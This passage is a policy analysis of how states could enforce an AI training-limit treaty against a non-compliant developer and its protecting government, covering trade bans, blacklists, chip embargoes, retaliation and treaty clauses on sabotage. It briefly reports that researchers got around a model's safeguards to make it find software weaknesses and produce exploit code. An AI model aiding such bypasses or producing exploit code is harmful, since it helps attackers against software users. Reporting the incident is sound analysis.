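Suppose the mid-sized country does $1 billion of AI-related trade a year that depends on its certificate. Keeping its market open to D still saves $200 million, but now puts up to $1 billion of trade at risk, so it will enforce the ban even if it expects the other countries to manage without it. There is some evidence that links to trade help. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims.

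But the threat depends on who else belongs. If the large bloc left and took $850 million of that trade with it, the country would be risking $150 million to save $200 million, and would probably leave too. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left, others could follow in a cascade. A weaker version, in which states only have to adopt the bans, would be easier to launch and would lose less when a big member left, but it would restore the original temptation.

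The system would be much weaker if neither the United States nor China ever joined. Members would have to ban most of the world's best models and the products that contain them. They would have few advanced chips to withhold in return, since American companies design most of them. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of states and expanding later. That could work if the first group included the United States or China. Without either, the bans would mainly hurt the members themselves, and other states would have little reason to join.

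Certifying countries is also a blunt way to deal with one company. If P's other developers earned $60 billion a year in the willing states, withdrawing P's certificate would put $76 billion a year at risk instead of D's $16 billion. Those developers would then press P to make D comply. But customers in the willing states would lose those developers' products as well as D's, so governments would hesitate much longer before acting. The recommendation therefore applies only to D.

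The proposal covers only civilian AI, so P could also exempt D's training run from the standards by putting the run under its defence ministry.

No such organisation exists three years later, and the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 also leaves enforcement to home states. The EU's AI Act uses a large market as leverage, but its requirements apply to each developer, not to the government behind it.

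### Whether trade law allows the bans

A ban on AI from uncertified countries would discriminate by origin, which trade law normally forbids. Trager and colleagues nevertheless think such a ban would probably be lawful. They assume that WTO law covers AI, though they accept that this is debatable.

The WTO's agreements on goods and services let members restrict trade when necessary to protect life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as an excuse to protect their own industry. Its agreement on technical rules for products favours rules that follow international standards, which the new organisation could provide.

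To decide whether a ban is necessary, WTO judges consider how important its aim is, how much the ban contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues are confident about the importance of the aim, given the risks of advanced AI. The ban's contribution and the alternatives to it depend on how governments design it. P would presumably argue that the willing states could test D's model themselves and admit it if it passed. Those states would need to explain that the agreement is meant to limit the size of training runs, which a test of the finished model cannot show.

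WTO agreements also let a member take action that it "considers necessary" for its essential security interests. But in 2019 a WTO panel held that judges can check whether one of the listed circumstances exists, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2022 panels rejected this defence for American tariffs on steel and aluminium. A refused inspection might not be serious enough to qualify as an emergency.

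A dispute about shrimp is probably a better guide, because it concerned a certificate for countries. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing nets with an escape hatch for sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted the aim of the ban but not the way the United States applied it, partly because it turned away shrimp caught with the right nets if the boat's home country had no certificate. The United States made the scheme more flexible and negotiated with the countries affected, and the judges upheld it in 2001.

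An AI ban should therefore exempt a developer that accepts inspection, even if its government has no certificate. P's other companies could then keep selling, which makes the ban easier to defend and less costly for customers. But the exemption also removes much of the pressure on P, so governments would have to choose between a ban that is legally safe and one that P fears.

### Lists that persuade banks

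A recommendation can also work without governments deciding to act each time if private companies act on it for their own reasons. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, relies on this. According to a book review on the legal site Lawfare, the FATF has no tool of its own for sanctioning financial activity and has come to depend on banks.

FATF experts evaluate each country's laws and how well those laws work. The FATF revises two public lists three times a year. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on the blacklist, and the FATF asks governments to protect their financial systems from these countries. The grey list is for countries that have promised to correct serious weaknesses by agreed deadlines. Minfin's *FATF виключила Монако та ще три країни із «сірого списку»* (2026), a Ukrainian financial news report, says 18 countries were on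 the grey list after the FATF removed Monaco and three others in October.

Morse argued in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that banks and investors may restrict a grey-listed country's access to capital because they treat the list as credible information about risk. They may do this even though the FATF does not tell banks to run extra checks on every payment to such a country. A bank also has to answer to its own regulator, and if it handles dirty money from a listed country, it can hardly claim that it wasn't warned.

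#### How much money a listing drives away

Economists disagree about the size of this effect. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund paper, gives the largest recent estimate. It compares 81 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017, 28 of which had been on the list.

Their main difficulty was that listed countries differ from others in many ways that also affect investment. They assembled 2,842 variables that might matter, including interest rates, credit ratings and combinations of these. They used lasso, a machine-learning method that drops variables with little predictive value. They ran it once to find what predicts capital flows and again to find what predicts a listing, and controlled for every variable that either run selected.

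Capital inflows fell by 7.6% of quarterly GDP around the time a country was listed (95% confidence interval about 4.6% to 10.5%). Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3% to 3.6% of GDP. Only about a quarter of emerging and developing economies had a worse quarterly fall in the global financial crisis.

The result depends a good deal on how long the effect is assumed to last. The estimated fall was 4.8% when Kida and Paetzold counted one quarter either side of the announcement, and 8.2% when they counted four. Only 0.7% of their observations involved a listing, though the estimate changed little when they artificially increased that share. Money had begun to leave some countries several quarters before the announcement, so investors were also reacting to other news.

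In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Their comparison of the periods shortly before and after publication showed a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. These results differ from the earlier study's partly because they tried to separate the effect of publication from the effect of what banks had already learned during the evaluation. Only 40% to 70% of the lost flows returned after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have closed.

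Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do*, doubt that blacklisting has a general effect. They repeated Morse's analysis, which had found that cross-border bank lending fell by about 14%. In a later version, they enlarged the sample from 656 to 2,680 observations, and the fall shrank to about 2%, too small to distinguish from chance. Their explanation is that banks have to consult many conflicting lists and can buy much more precise information about individual clients. Governments still change their laws because they believe a listing would hurt them.

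The smaller estimates seem more plausible, at least for countries that depend on foreign finance. Fear of a list can change laws even if the list does little damage, which is encouraging for an AI body. But P may be less afraid, because its economists can read the same studies. Kida and Paetzold left China out because of its size, and Lagarda and Verastegui found the effect concentrated in emerging and developing economies, so neither study provides much evidence about a great power.

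New laws are also a poor measure of success. Trager and colleagues report that countries' compliance with the FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that evaluators rated 84% of the results they assessed in the least developed countries as having low effectiveness. Poor countries have also borne much of the burden. IFC Review's *A united front* reports that over a third of the least developed countries have been on the grey list, and that the FATF has given priority to higher-income countries since June 2024.

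For AI, insurers and regulated customers could take the place of the banks. If financial supervisors in the willing states required banks to justify using any model from a listed country, many would switch to another developer even without a ban.

#### Russia: suspended but not listed

The FATF has had some success against a permanent member of the Security Council. In 2000 it put Russia on an earlier blacklist of uncooperative countries. Russia passed a law against money laundering the next year, left the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003. At the time Russia wanted to join the FATF and attract foreign money, and no group of large economies was protecting it.

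The second attempt has not gone nearly as far. FATF (2024) reproduces the February 2023 decision that suspended Russia's membership because of its invasion of Ukraine. Russia still had to apply the FATF's standards and pay its contributions, and it kept its rights in the Eurasian regional group. TASS's *FATF avoids putting Russia on its penalty lists* quotes the Russian regulator as saying that the suspension created no duties or restrictions for banks in Russia or abroad. The regulator had an obvious interest in playing down the decision, but nothing in the FATF's statement contradicts its claim.

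Unlike the loss of its seat, a blacklisting of Russia would have called on banks everywhere to treat Russian business as high-risk. Ukraine has repeatedly asked for one, citing Russia's dealings with Iran and North Korea. In October 2024 China, India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Brazil opposed the request, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Global financial watchdog FATF once again refuses to include Russia* (2024). The FATF decides by consensus, so five large members are more than enough to block a listing. They had accepted Russia losing its seat, but a listing would have disrupted their own banks' business.

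Minfin's *FATF додала Кувейт та Папуа — Нову Гвінею до «сірого» списку* (2026) reports that the February 2026 meeting made no new decision on Russia. Vesti.ru's *FATF*, from the Russian state broadcaster, confirms that Russia was still suspended and on neither list at the end of October.

The European Commission put Russia on the EU's own list of high-risk countries in 2025 without waiting for wider agreement. A smaller group can therefore act when a larger one cannot agree, but only if its own members agree on the target. In 2019, the EU's governments unanimously rejected a list proposed by the Commission that included Saudi Arabia and four American territories.

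### Withholding chips and computing power

Governments can also pressure D by refusing to supply it. Companies in several countries contribute to each advanced AI chip, and some steps have only one to three serious suppliers.

| Step | Main suppliers | What willing states could withhold from an American developer | What they could withhold from a Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing chips | United States; China for its own market | Very little, as its suppliers are at home | American chips, if Washington agrees |
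| Machines that print the finest circuits | Netherlands (ASML), with German optics | New machines and repairs for the factories that supply it | Repairs and older machines, since the Netherlands already withholds the newest |
| Wafers and chemicals | Japan | Materials for the factories that supply it | The same |
| Making the most advanced chips | Taiwan (TSMC), with some production in the United States and South Korea | Most of its future chips | Little beyond orders that it disguises, because of existing restrictions |
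| Fast memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) and the United States (Micron) | Most of the memory its chips need | Supplies that existing restrictions still allow |
| Cloud computing | United States and China | Data centres on their territory | The same |

Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan could in principle stop an American developer from expanding, but they are very unlikely to try. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and the most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML use a light source that it makes in San Diego. Taiwan is also not a UN member, and China would probably keep it out of any AI body linked to the UN. Taiwan, which has the most leverage, might then have no vote in the body and no duty to follow its recommendations.

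These governments have already used much of their leverage over Chinese developers. The United States began restricting advanced chips in 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan restricted chipmaking machinery in 2023. The three governments cannot threaten to withhold products they have already stopped selling, but they could offer to resume sales in return for inspections. Access to better chips might do more than another ban to persuade a Chinese developer to agree. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for such exports but not sufficient, because governments also restrict them to hold back rivals. That weakens the offer, since China could meet the standards and still not get the chips.

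If the developer is American, China has some leverage. It refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths, which electronics manufacturers need, and it has restricted exports of both. Other governments would find it hard to tell whether China was enforcing an AI agreement or helping its own developers.

A ban on chips also takes time to work. D already has the chips for its current run, so an embargo from 15 April would not delay the end of that run on 29 July, but it would hurt the next one. If D's competitors doubled their computing power every year and D could add none, D's computing power would halve each year relative to theirs. D might anticipate the ban and stockpile chips, so governments should stop deliveries on the day they announce it.

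The willing states can cut off cloud computing faster, but D can move its work to data centres in P. It can also serve foreign customers from there, so refusing to host its models abroad would only make the service a little slower. The willing states would also have to ban their customers from using the models.

The willing states depend on P's technology too. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline to comply. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026) reports President Macron's warning that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access like a light. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

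### Macron's condition for selling AI

Macron's more recent idea is to make market access depend on what developers promise. On 9 November 2026 he launched the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security that governments and companies can both sign. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) lists the declaration's three priorities as independent public assessment of the most advanced models, faster sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers.

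Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that developers commit to disclosing known risks and planning ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover both misuse and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

Two weeks later, at the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should have to agree to these principles to gain access to markets. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to the news agency dpa-AFX. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but The Next Web reported that the United States had not signed. Developers will evidently accept some commitments that their home state avoids, and the prospect of losing customers could persuade other developers to do the same.

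Signing the Call is too easy to serve as a condition of sale, though, because D could sign and then turn inspectors away. A workable condition would have to concern what D does, such as whether independent evaluators have examined its model in the past year. The condition should apply to every developer, which would also make it easier to defend under trade law.

France could not introduce such a condition alone, because EU members jointly set the rules for selling AI models in their market. Other signatories may not want one. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could monitor models in different ways. Macron's proposal also lacks the clause that penalises governments for not enforcing, so a signatory could keep its market open while the EU lost D's services. The United Kingdom wants to take the subject to the G20, which it chairs in 2027, but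 both the United States and China would have to agree to anything adopted there.

### How much uptake would change D's mind

If all the willing states apply the recommendation, D loses $16 billion a year to protect a gain of $12 billion. Sanctions therefore deter D only if uptake is above 12/16, or 75%.

This assumes that D loses the whole value of every sale the sanctions block. In reality some customers will reach D's models through resellers, and D will save on computing and staff when it has fewer customers. The calculation then becomes

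uptake needed = gain from the breach ÷ (market × share of blocked revenue that D really loses).

| Assumption | Market | Share really lost | Gain from the breach | Uptake needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $16 billion | 100% | $12 billion | 75% |
| Resellers rescue a tenth of the sales | $16 billion | 90% | $12 billion | 83% |
| D also saves a fifth of the remaining loss in costs | $16 billion | 72% | $12 billion | Impossible |
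| The same, but the states "elsewhere" could join in | $22 billion | 72% | $12 billion | 76% |
| The states "elsewhere" could join in, with no resellers or savings | $22 billion | 100% | $12 billion | 55% |
| The breach is worth half as much | $16 billion | 100% | $6 billion | 38% |
| The breach is worth $20 billion | $16 billion | 100% | $20 billion | Impossible |

Even if every willing state acts, fairly ordinary leakage and saved costs are enough to make the breach profitable. The most useful remedy is to bring in the states "elsewhere", whose $6 billion restores a margin for error. Outsiders know less about the gain than about any other figure. If D believes the disputed run will put it years ahead of its competitors, $12 billion could be far too low, and lost sales may not deter it at all. P could also raise the threshold by paying part of D's losses.

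Which governments act matters a great deal. Among the ten invented governments, the large bloc and the three mid-sized countries control $13 billion, or 81% of the market, so these four could deter D without the rest. The nine governments outside the bloc control only 56%, so all nine could obey the recommendation and D would still come out ahead. If resellers recover a tenth of the lost sales, the four largest take away only $11.7 billion and would need one small country to join them to deter D. The council's diplomats should spend most of their time on the bloc, and then on whichever neighbour the resellers are likely to use.

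D has to decide whether to refuse inspection before it knows what governments will do. If it thinks full and half uptake are equally likely, it expects to lose $12 billion, the same amount it would gain by refusing. If the chance of full uptake rises to two thirds, the expected loss is $13.3 billion and D does better to let the inspectors in. A government can affect that choice if, by February 2027, it has passed a law excluding uninspected models. A promise in April is too late, because D has already turned the inspectors away and the run is six weeks old.

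## Withstanding retaliation from the protecting power

Governments that shut D out should expect P to respond. P can subsidise D to soften the penalty. It can also retaliate against the penalty's supporters with tariffs, visa bans, sanctions on the body's staff, withheld contributions or a cut in AI services, or it can leave the body. No AI agreement yet exists over which a state could retaliate, but the United States and China have used most of these methods in other disputes.

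### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. The United States is not a member, but the court can try citizens of non-members for crimes committed on a member's territory. It opened an investigation that covered American forces in Afghanistan. In November 2024 it issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza.

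In February 2025 President Trump signed an order that lets his government freeze the American assets of anyone who takes part in or helps with International Criminal Court cases against Americans or citizens of allied countries. The order's stated reason is that the court acted "without a legitimate basis" against these people, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide, *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026). By August 2026 the sanctions covered nine of the court's eighteen judges, both deputy prosecutors, the former chief prosecutor and another member of the prosecution staff. They also covered a UN human rights expert and three Palestinian organisations.

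The sanctions affect more than travel to the United States. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the court, told the Associated Press that she lost her credit cards and that Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her (*ICC slams US decision to sanction the court’s president*, 2026).

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself, barring American companies and citizens from dealing with it. A temporary licence allows existing business to continue until 7 April 2027. The State Department said this would give the court's members time to make "meaningful progress" on American concerns. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC", as quoted in Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC* (2026).

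Associated Press' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* describes some of the sanctions' effects. The court had to move its annual assembly from New York to The Hague. A medical project for victims is more than a year late because a partner organisation pulled out. Seven countries have announced in the past year that they are leaving, and Chad cited the United States. ABC Color's *La CPI pide una “solución bancaria soberana” ante rechazo por bancos* (2026) reports that the court's registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, told members in December that some banks refuse the court's payments even where the law allows them, because they think the risk is too high.

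The International Criminal Court is still working. Its trial of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte opened on 30 November, and it has received more than 95% of this year's contributions. The expiry of the licence in April will be a harder test of whether the court can keep working.

The court's member states may give in before its judges do. Diplomats have circulated ideas for restricting the court's jurisdiction and exempting sitting heads of state. But two thirds of the members must approve any change to the court's founding treaty, and the change must then be ratified. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* cites an estimate that a vote could take place in December 2027 at the earliest, eight months after the licence expires. Members who want to give in therefore cannot change the treaty by the American deadline. An AI treaty could make its penalty rules equally slow to amend,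 while leaving the training limit easier to change as technology develops.

### American pressure over EU digital rules

The dispute over the EU's digital laws suggests that a dispute about a company would be no calmer than the one about the court, though D's supporters might expect it to be, because the court was pursuing political leaders for war crimes.

In August 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory towards American companies. On 5 December the European Commission fined X. Eleven days later the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named several, including the software maker SAP and the AI developer Mistral.

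On 23 December the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create the Digital Services Act, and the other four worked for groups that campaign against online hatred and disinformation. Rubio accused them of pressing American platforms to censor American opinions. One of the campaigners, Imran Ahmed, was already living in the United States, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

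The EU protested and left both the law and the fine in place. The effect on its later decisions is harder to judge, since regulators rarely announce the cases they decide not to open. Chatham House lists fear of an American backlash, along with industry pressure and worries about growth, among the reasons the EU has moved away from safety and towards competitiveness. An official working on D's case might also think of Breton, who was banned a year after leaving office.

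### China's tariffs on Australia

China's dispute with Australia began in April 2020, when the Australian government called for an independent international inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, suggested that health investigators should have powers like those of weapons inspectors.

In May China imposed duties of about 80% on Australian barley. It later taxed or obstructed wine, coal, beef, timber and lobster. Its official reasons were dumping, subsidies and problems with the goods. But in November the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of fourteen grievances that included the call for an inquiry.

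The duties almost wiped out a wine trade worth over A$1 billion a year. Barley and coal producers did much better because they found buyers elsewhere. Australia did not withdraw its call. China dropped the barley duties in August 2023 and the wine duties in March 2024, after a change of government in Canberra had improved relations.

The day after China announced the barley duties, the World Health Assembly asked for an impartial review of the international response to the pandemic. More than 120 countries sponsored the resolution, and China accepted it. The resolution was milder than what Australia had wanted, but China had still punished the government that spoke first. If one country announced measures against D a week before the others, it would probably suffer more than its share of P's retaliation. The willing states should therefore all announce theirs on the same day.

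### Losing access to the protecting power's models

P could also cut off AI services that the willing states depend on. No government has yet done this to punish another state, but the United States showed in June 2026 how quickly a government could do it.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

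Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive cited national security but did not specify the concern. The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it find weaknesses in software and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work and that less capable models could do the same. Whether or not that is right, the government was worried about misuse of the models and was not retaliating against any country.

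Other governments still saw how exposed they were. At the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, Macron welcomed American recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction (Newsday, 2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, argued that sharing the best models was in both sides' "mutual interest". The National reported that the Europeans hoped to be recognised as "trusted partners" with continued access.

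Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users worldwide could use Fable 5 again the next day, after 19 days without it. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard against the technique in the Amazon report and promised the government early access to some future models. Noqta (2026) reports that the government warned in its official letter lifting the controls that they could return if "circumstances change".

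The requests for trusted status suggest how P could divide a coalition. It could cut off all the willing states, then restore access to any that reopened its market to D. P is unlikely to block D's own models, since that would enforce the coalition's penalty. It would have to block its other developers' models, which in the earlier example earned $60 billion a year in the willing states. Cutting off all ten governments would therefore be expensive, but cutting off one small country would be quite cheap.

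### How a subsidy makes threats more effective

P's simplest option is to pay D. Without a subsidy, D gives in once uptake passes 75%. A subsidy that lasts as long as D holds out adds to the $12 billion a year that the breach is worth to D. If P paid $3 billion a year, the willing states would have to take away $15 billion of their $16 billion market to make D give in.

| Yearly subsidy from P | What D gains by refusing | Uptake needed | Sales that must survive for D to hold out |
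|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12 billion | 75% | More than $4 billion |
| $3 billion | $15 billion | 94% | More than $1 billion |
| $4 billion | $16 billion | 100% | Any at all |
| $5 billion | $17 billion | Impossible | None |

At exactly 100%, D only breaks even, so $4 billion is enough in practice to defeat the sanctions. A great power could easily afford this and could disguise it as a government contract.

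The subsidy also makes P's threats more effective. Without it, P would have to frighten off countries that make up more than $4 billion of the market, for example two of the three mid-sized countries and one of the small ones. With a $3 billion subsidy, P would only have to frighten off one mid-sized country or three small ones. It could concentrate its tariffs on whichever government had the weakest majority.

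P may not need to pay in advance. It could promise to cover a quarter of any sales that D loses to sanctions. D would then lose at most $12 billion, the same amount it gains. The promise therefore has the same effect as the $4 billion subsidy, but it costs P nothing if the willing states give up before imposing any sanctions.

The best defence is a larger market. If the states "elsewhere" joined in, the required uptake with a $3 billion subsidy would fall from 94% to 68% of the $22 billion total. Rules against subsidies would help less. The WTO's subsidy agreement covers goods, and D mostly sells services. The EU can act against foreign subsidies that distort its own market, but by then D would no longer be selling there.

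### Which defences have worked

Acting together is the most promising defence, but it has not always been enough. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, allows it to respond with tariffs or limits on public contracts when another country puts economic pressure on any of its members. The EU did not use this law in its first two years, despite repeated American threats, so the evidence that it deters anyone is weak. In July 2025 the EU also accepted an American tariff of 15% on most of its exports without applying the countermeasures it had prepared, because it judged that a fight would be worse than a bad deal, even with its very large market.

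A compensation fund could stop P from forcing governments to give in one at a time. Lithuania received some help of this kind after it let Taiwan open an office under Taiwan's own name in 2021 and China obstructed Lithuanian exports. The European Commission approved €130 million of Lithuanian loans to affected companies, and Taiwan offered an investment fund and credit. Lithuania kept the office open through the worst of the pressure. However, only about 1% of its exports had gone to China, so it was fairly easy to support.

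Suppose that P's tariffs cost one of the mid-sized countries $1 billion a year. If the ten governments shared the loss in proportion to D's sales in each of them, that country would bear $125 million and the large bloc about $440 million. The country's finance minister could accept that loss. But the governments would have to agree on the shares before P imposed the tariffs, and the fund would be of little use if P targeted all ten at once, because it spreads losses among them without reducing the total.

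There is less evidence for phased measures. They leave the willing states with further measures to threaten, but they also give P time to prepare. The ICC has used its six-month grace period to collect contributions early, replace software and look for a safer bank, and P and D would presumably use any delay just as well. The limited first step on 15 April, when governments stop signing new contracts with D, might provoke less retaliation than closing the market at once, though no case here shows that it would.

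#### Laws against obeying foreign sanctions

The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with the foreign sanctions it lists. The Commission could add the American order against the ICC to the list. The Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) asked the Commission to do so in October, warning that European banks and insurers could face American penalties for serving the court. The Dutch foreign minister called the statute a "nuclear option", though his government wanted it ready, according to Voice of Vienna's *Europe Moves to Protect ICC From US Measures*. News' *EU Comission prepares for all scenarios to protect ICC amid US sanctions* (2026) reported that on 4 December the Commission still would not say whether it would use the statute. It had only published a notice encouraging companies to keep serving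 the court.

The EU's blocking statute has a poor record. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group, favours using it, but its brief *Defending Justice* (2025) concedes that governments have applied it rarely and inconsistently. In 2018 the EU extended the statute to renewed American sanctions on Iran, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because they had far more business in the United States. European governments also set up a payment channel for trade with Iran, which completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

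A blocking law makes a company choose between paying a fine at home and losing P's market, and losing the market often costs much more. The law could still help a local bank that does no business in P and mainly wants a legal justification for keeping an account open.

#### Other suppliers

The ICC has had more success replacing suppliers. It has finished moving to a new digital system that uses open-source programs instead of Microsoft's. The Week's *America’s war on the ICC* reports that the court has also ended its relationship with the insurer Axa, which does business in the United States.

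Replacing advanced AI models would be harder for whole countries than changing office software was for one court. The extra money France has promised its AI industry will take years to produce results. The willing states could keep copies of models with published weights, since P cannot switch those off remotely. They could also buy from P's main rival, but would then depend on a different great power, whose developer might also refuse an inspection later.

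#### Money and bank accounts

Other members can replace a great power's contributions if they have enough time. In 2011 the United States stopped paying its 22% share of the regular budget of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, because UNESCO had admitted Palestine. UNESCO cut programmes and jobs but kept Palestine as a member. By 2025, when the United States announced that it would leave again, UNESCO said the American share of its total budget was 8%.

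The ICC's experience shows that an organisation also has to be able to spend its money. Zavala Giler told the members that "banking continuity is institutional continuity". Amnesty International and another human rights group want the European Central Bank to open an account for the court, which they say its statute allows (Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From 'Financial Strangulation' by Trump*). Diplomats hope for a solution by mid-February, but nobody has tested such an account.

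An AI body should prepare for retaliation before it has a case. It could limit each member's share of the budget, hold a year's spending in reserve, and open accounts at central banks in several willing states.

#### Immunity for staff

Treaties usually protect the staff of international bodies from arrest and lawsuits over their official work, but the American sanctions involve neither. Prost's credit cards stopped working despite her immunity as a judge. The ICC has a separate agreement on these protections, which the Coalition for the ICC urges more members to ratify, but the United States has not joined it.

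An AI treaty should go further and require members to provide the body's staff with working bank accounts, insurance and visas. It could also treat sanctions on inspectors as a separate breach, which would matter if P were a member. The body's headquarters should not be in P, or it might have to move its meetings at short notice as the ICC did.

### Whether penalties would drive the great powers away

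Some defenders of the veto would say that this planning misses the main danger, which is that P may respond to a penalty on D by leaving the body and taking its other developers with it. The other great power would then have little reason to stay. P could also set up a rival scheme, as the United States did when it offered mining permits outside the seabed regime. By penalising one company, the willing states would have lost the only forum in which the leading AI powers dealt with each other.

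Chatham House judges that enforceable AI agreements are currently politically untenable for both leading powers. The United States has no incentive to bind an industry it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept outsiders' access to confidential model weights and training processes. The two also seem to agree about international courts. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) reports that a recent summit of China, Russia and the United States produced a declaration that the ICC and similar bodies should not "abuse their jurisdiction".

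But a promise never to penalise anyone would not guarantee that P stayed. The United States has left the World Health Organization and, twice, the Paris climate agreement, though neither can fine it or close its markets. It has also returned to some bodies after a change of president, including UNESCO in 2023.

A great power can damage an international body without being a member of it. The United States has never been a member of the ICC but is trying to dismantle it. If P could reach a body's staff and money, that body would be at risk of retaliation whether or not P was a member.

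How much the inspectors lose if P leaves also depends on how many of its developers cooperate. Suppose P has five large developers and only D refuses inspection. If P leaves, the inspectors could lose access to the other four, which is a lot to lose for punishing one refusal. If all five refuse, the inspectors have much less to lose. In either case, if the inspectors ignore the refusal, P's rival will not keep its own developers below the training limit for long while D trains above it.

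The risk that P will leave is a good reason for the willing states to start with limited measures that apply only to D and end automatically when D complies. They should also keep urgent security warnings and technical talks going even if P leaves, perhaps under a separate agreement without penalties. But they should not drop the case whenever P threatens to leave, because that would give P a veto over the recommendation as well as the binding order, even without a seat on the council.

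The treaty can discourage P from leaving by requiring twelve months' notice, during which inspections continue, and by ending the certificates of P's developers when P leaves. P's four cooperative companies would then have a year to persuade their government that D's training run is not worth losing their foreign sales.

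## Force and sabotage by individual states as a last resort

If the protecting power subsidises the developer and scares enough governments out of enforcing sanctions, the sanctions fail and the training run continues. Some proposals would then let individual states stop the run by sabotage or military force. No existing AI treaty gives states that right. Both of MIRI's draft treaties would, and another group of researchers expects great powers to use sabotage or force even without a treaty.

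MIRI's drafts go this far because their purpose is to prevent *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Much of the case for force depends on MIRI's expectation that superintelligence will cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods.

### Article XII of the book's treaty

Article XII, published in full on the If Anyone Builds It website, lets any treaty member take "protective actions" against a government or company without first asking the treaty's council. The member needs "credible evidence" that the target is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to.

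The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* counts unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the acting state would not have to prove what the developer intended. D's run would qualify if it was over the limit, even if D only wanted a better office assistant. The draft would also accept "credible evidence" as grounds for a military attack, which is a low standard, about what an AI body should need to request an inspection.

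Except in emergencies, a state has to try other measures first, such as economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. But in the invented timetable, governments close their markets to D on 15 May 2027, when the run has only 75 days left. Almost any case that reached this stage would be urgent, so states could easily end up using the emergency exception routinely.

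The permitted actions include hacking to sabotage AI development, seizing chips, disabling facilities and destroying AI hardware by military means. They must be necessary and proportionate, and the acting state must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical". It may not use the article as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government.

The state must also publish a statement, when the action starts or as soon as security permits, that explains the action's purpose, the activities and assets targeted, and the conditions under which it will end. The state must stop once the treaty's agency certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, the target verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or the state itself decides that the threat has passed.

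The council reviews every action afterwards. If it finds one unjustified, the attacker faces the same measures as any other violator, such as the loss of AI hardware or a call for sanctions. These penalties are light for an attack as serious as bombing the wrong building. Under the November agreement, the United States and China must both consent to council decisions, so either could attack and then block a finding against itself.

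Scher and colleagues wrote the threat down, though similar agreements leave it implicit, because they think it is central to making states comply. They think states should therefore know what would trigger it, and that written conditions make abuse harder. Their draft also gives a suspected member only 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, in the hope that others will wait for a ruling before they act. They accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

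### What a promise not to retaliate is worth

Members would promise not to treat "measured" protective actions as provocations or answer them with reprisals or sanctions. The promise covers only actions that meet the article's conditions, and P would be judging whether an attack on its own territory met them within hours of the attack. P could decide that the attack was excessive and retaliate without admitting that it had broken its promise. The council's review would come too late to prevent the retaliation.

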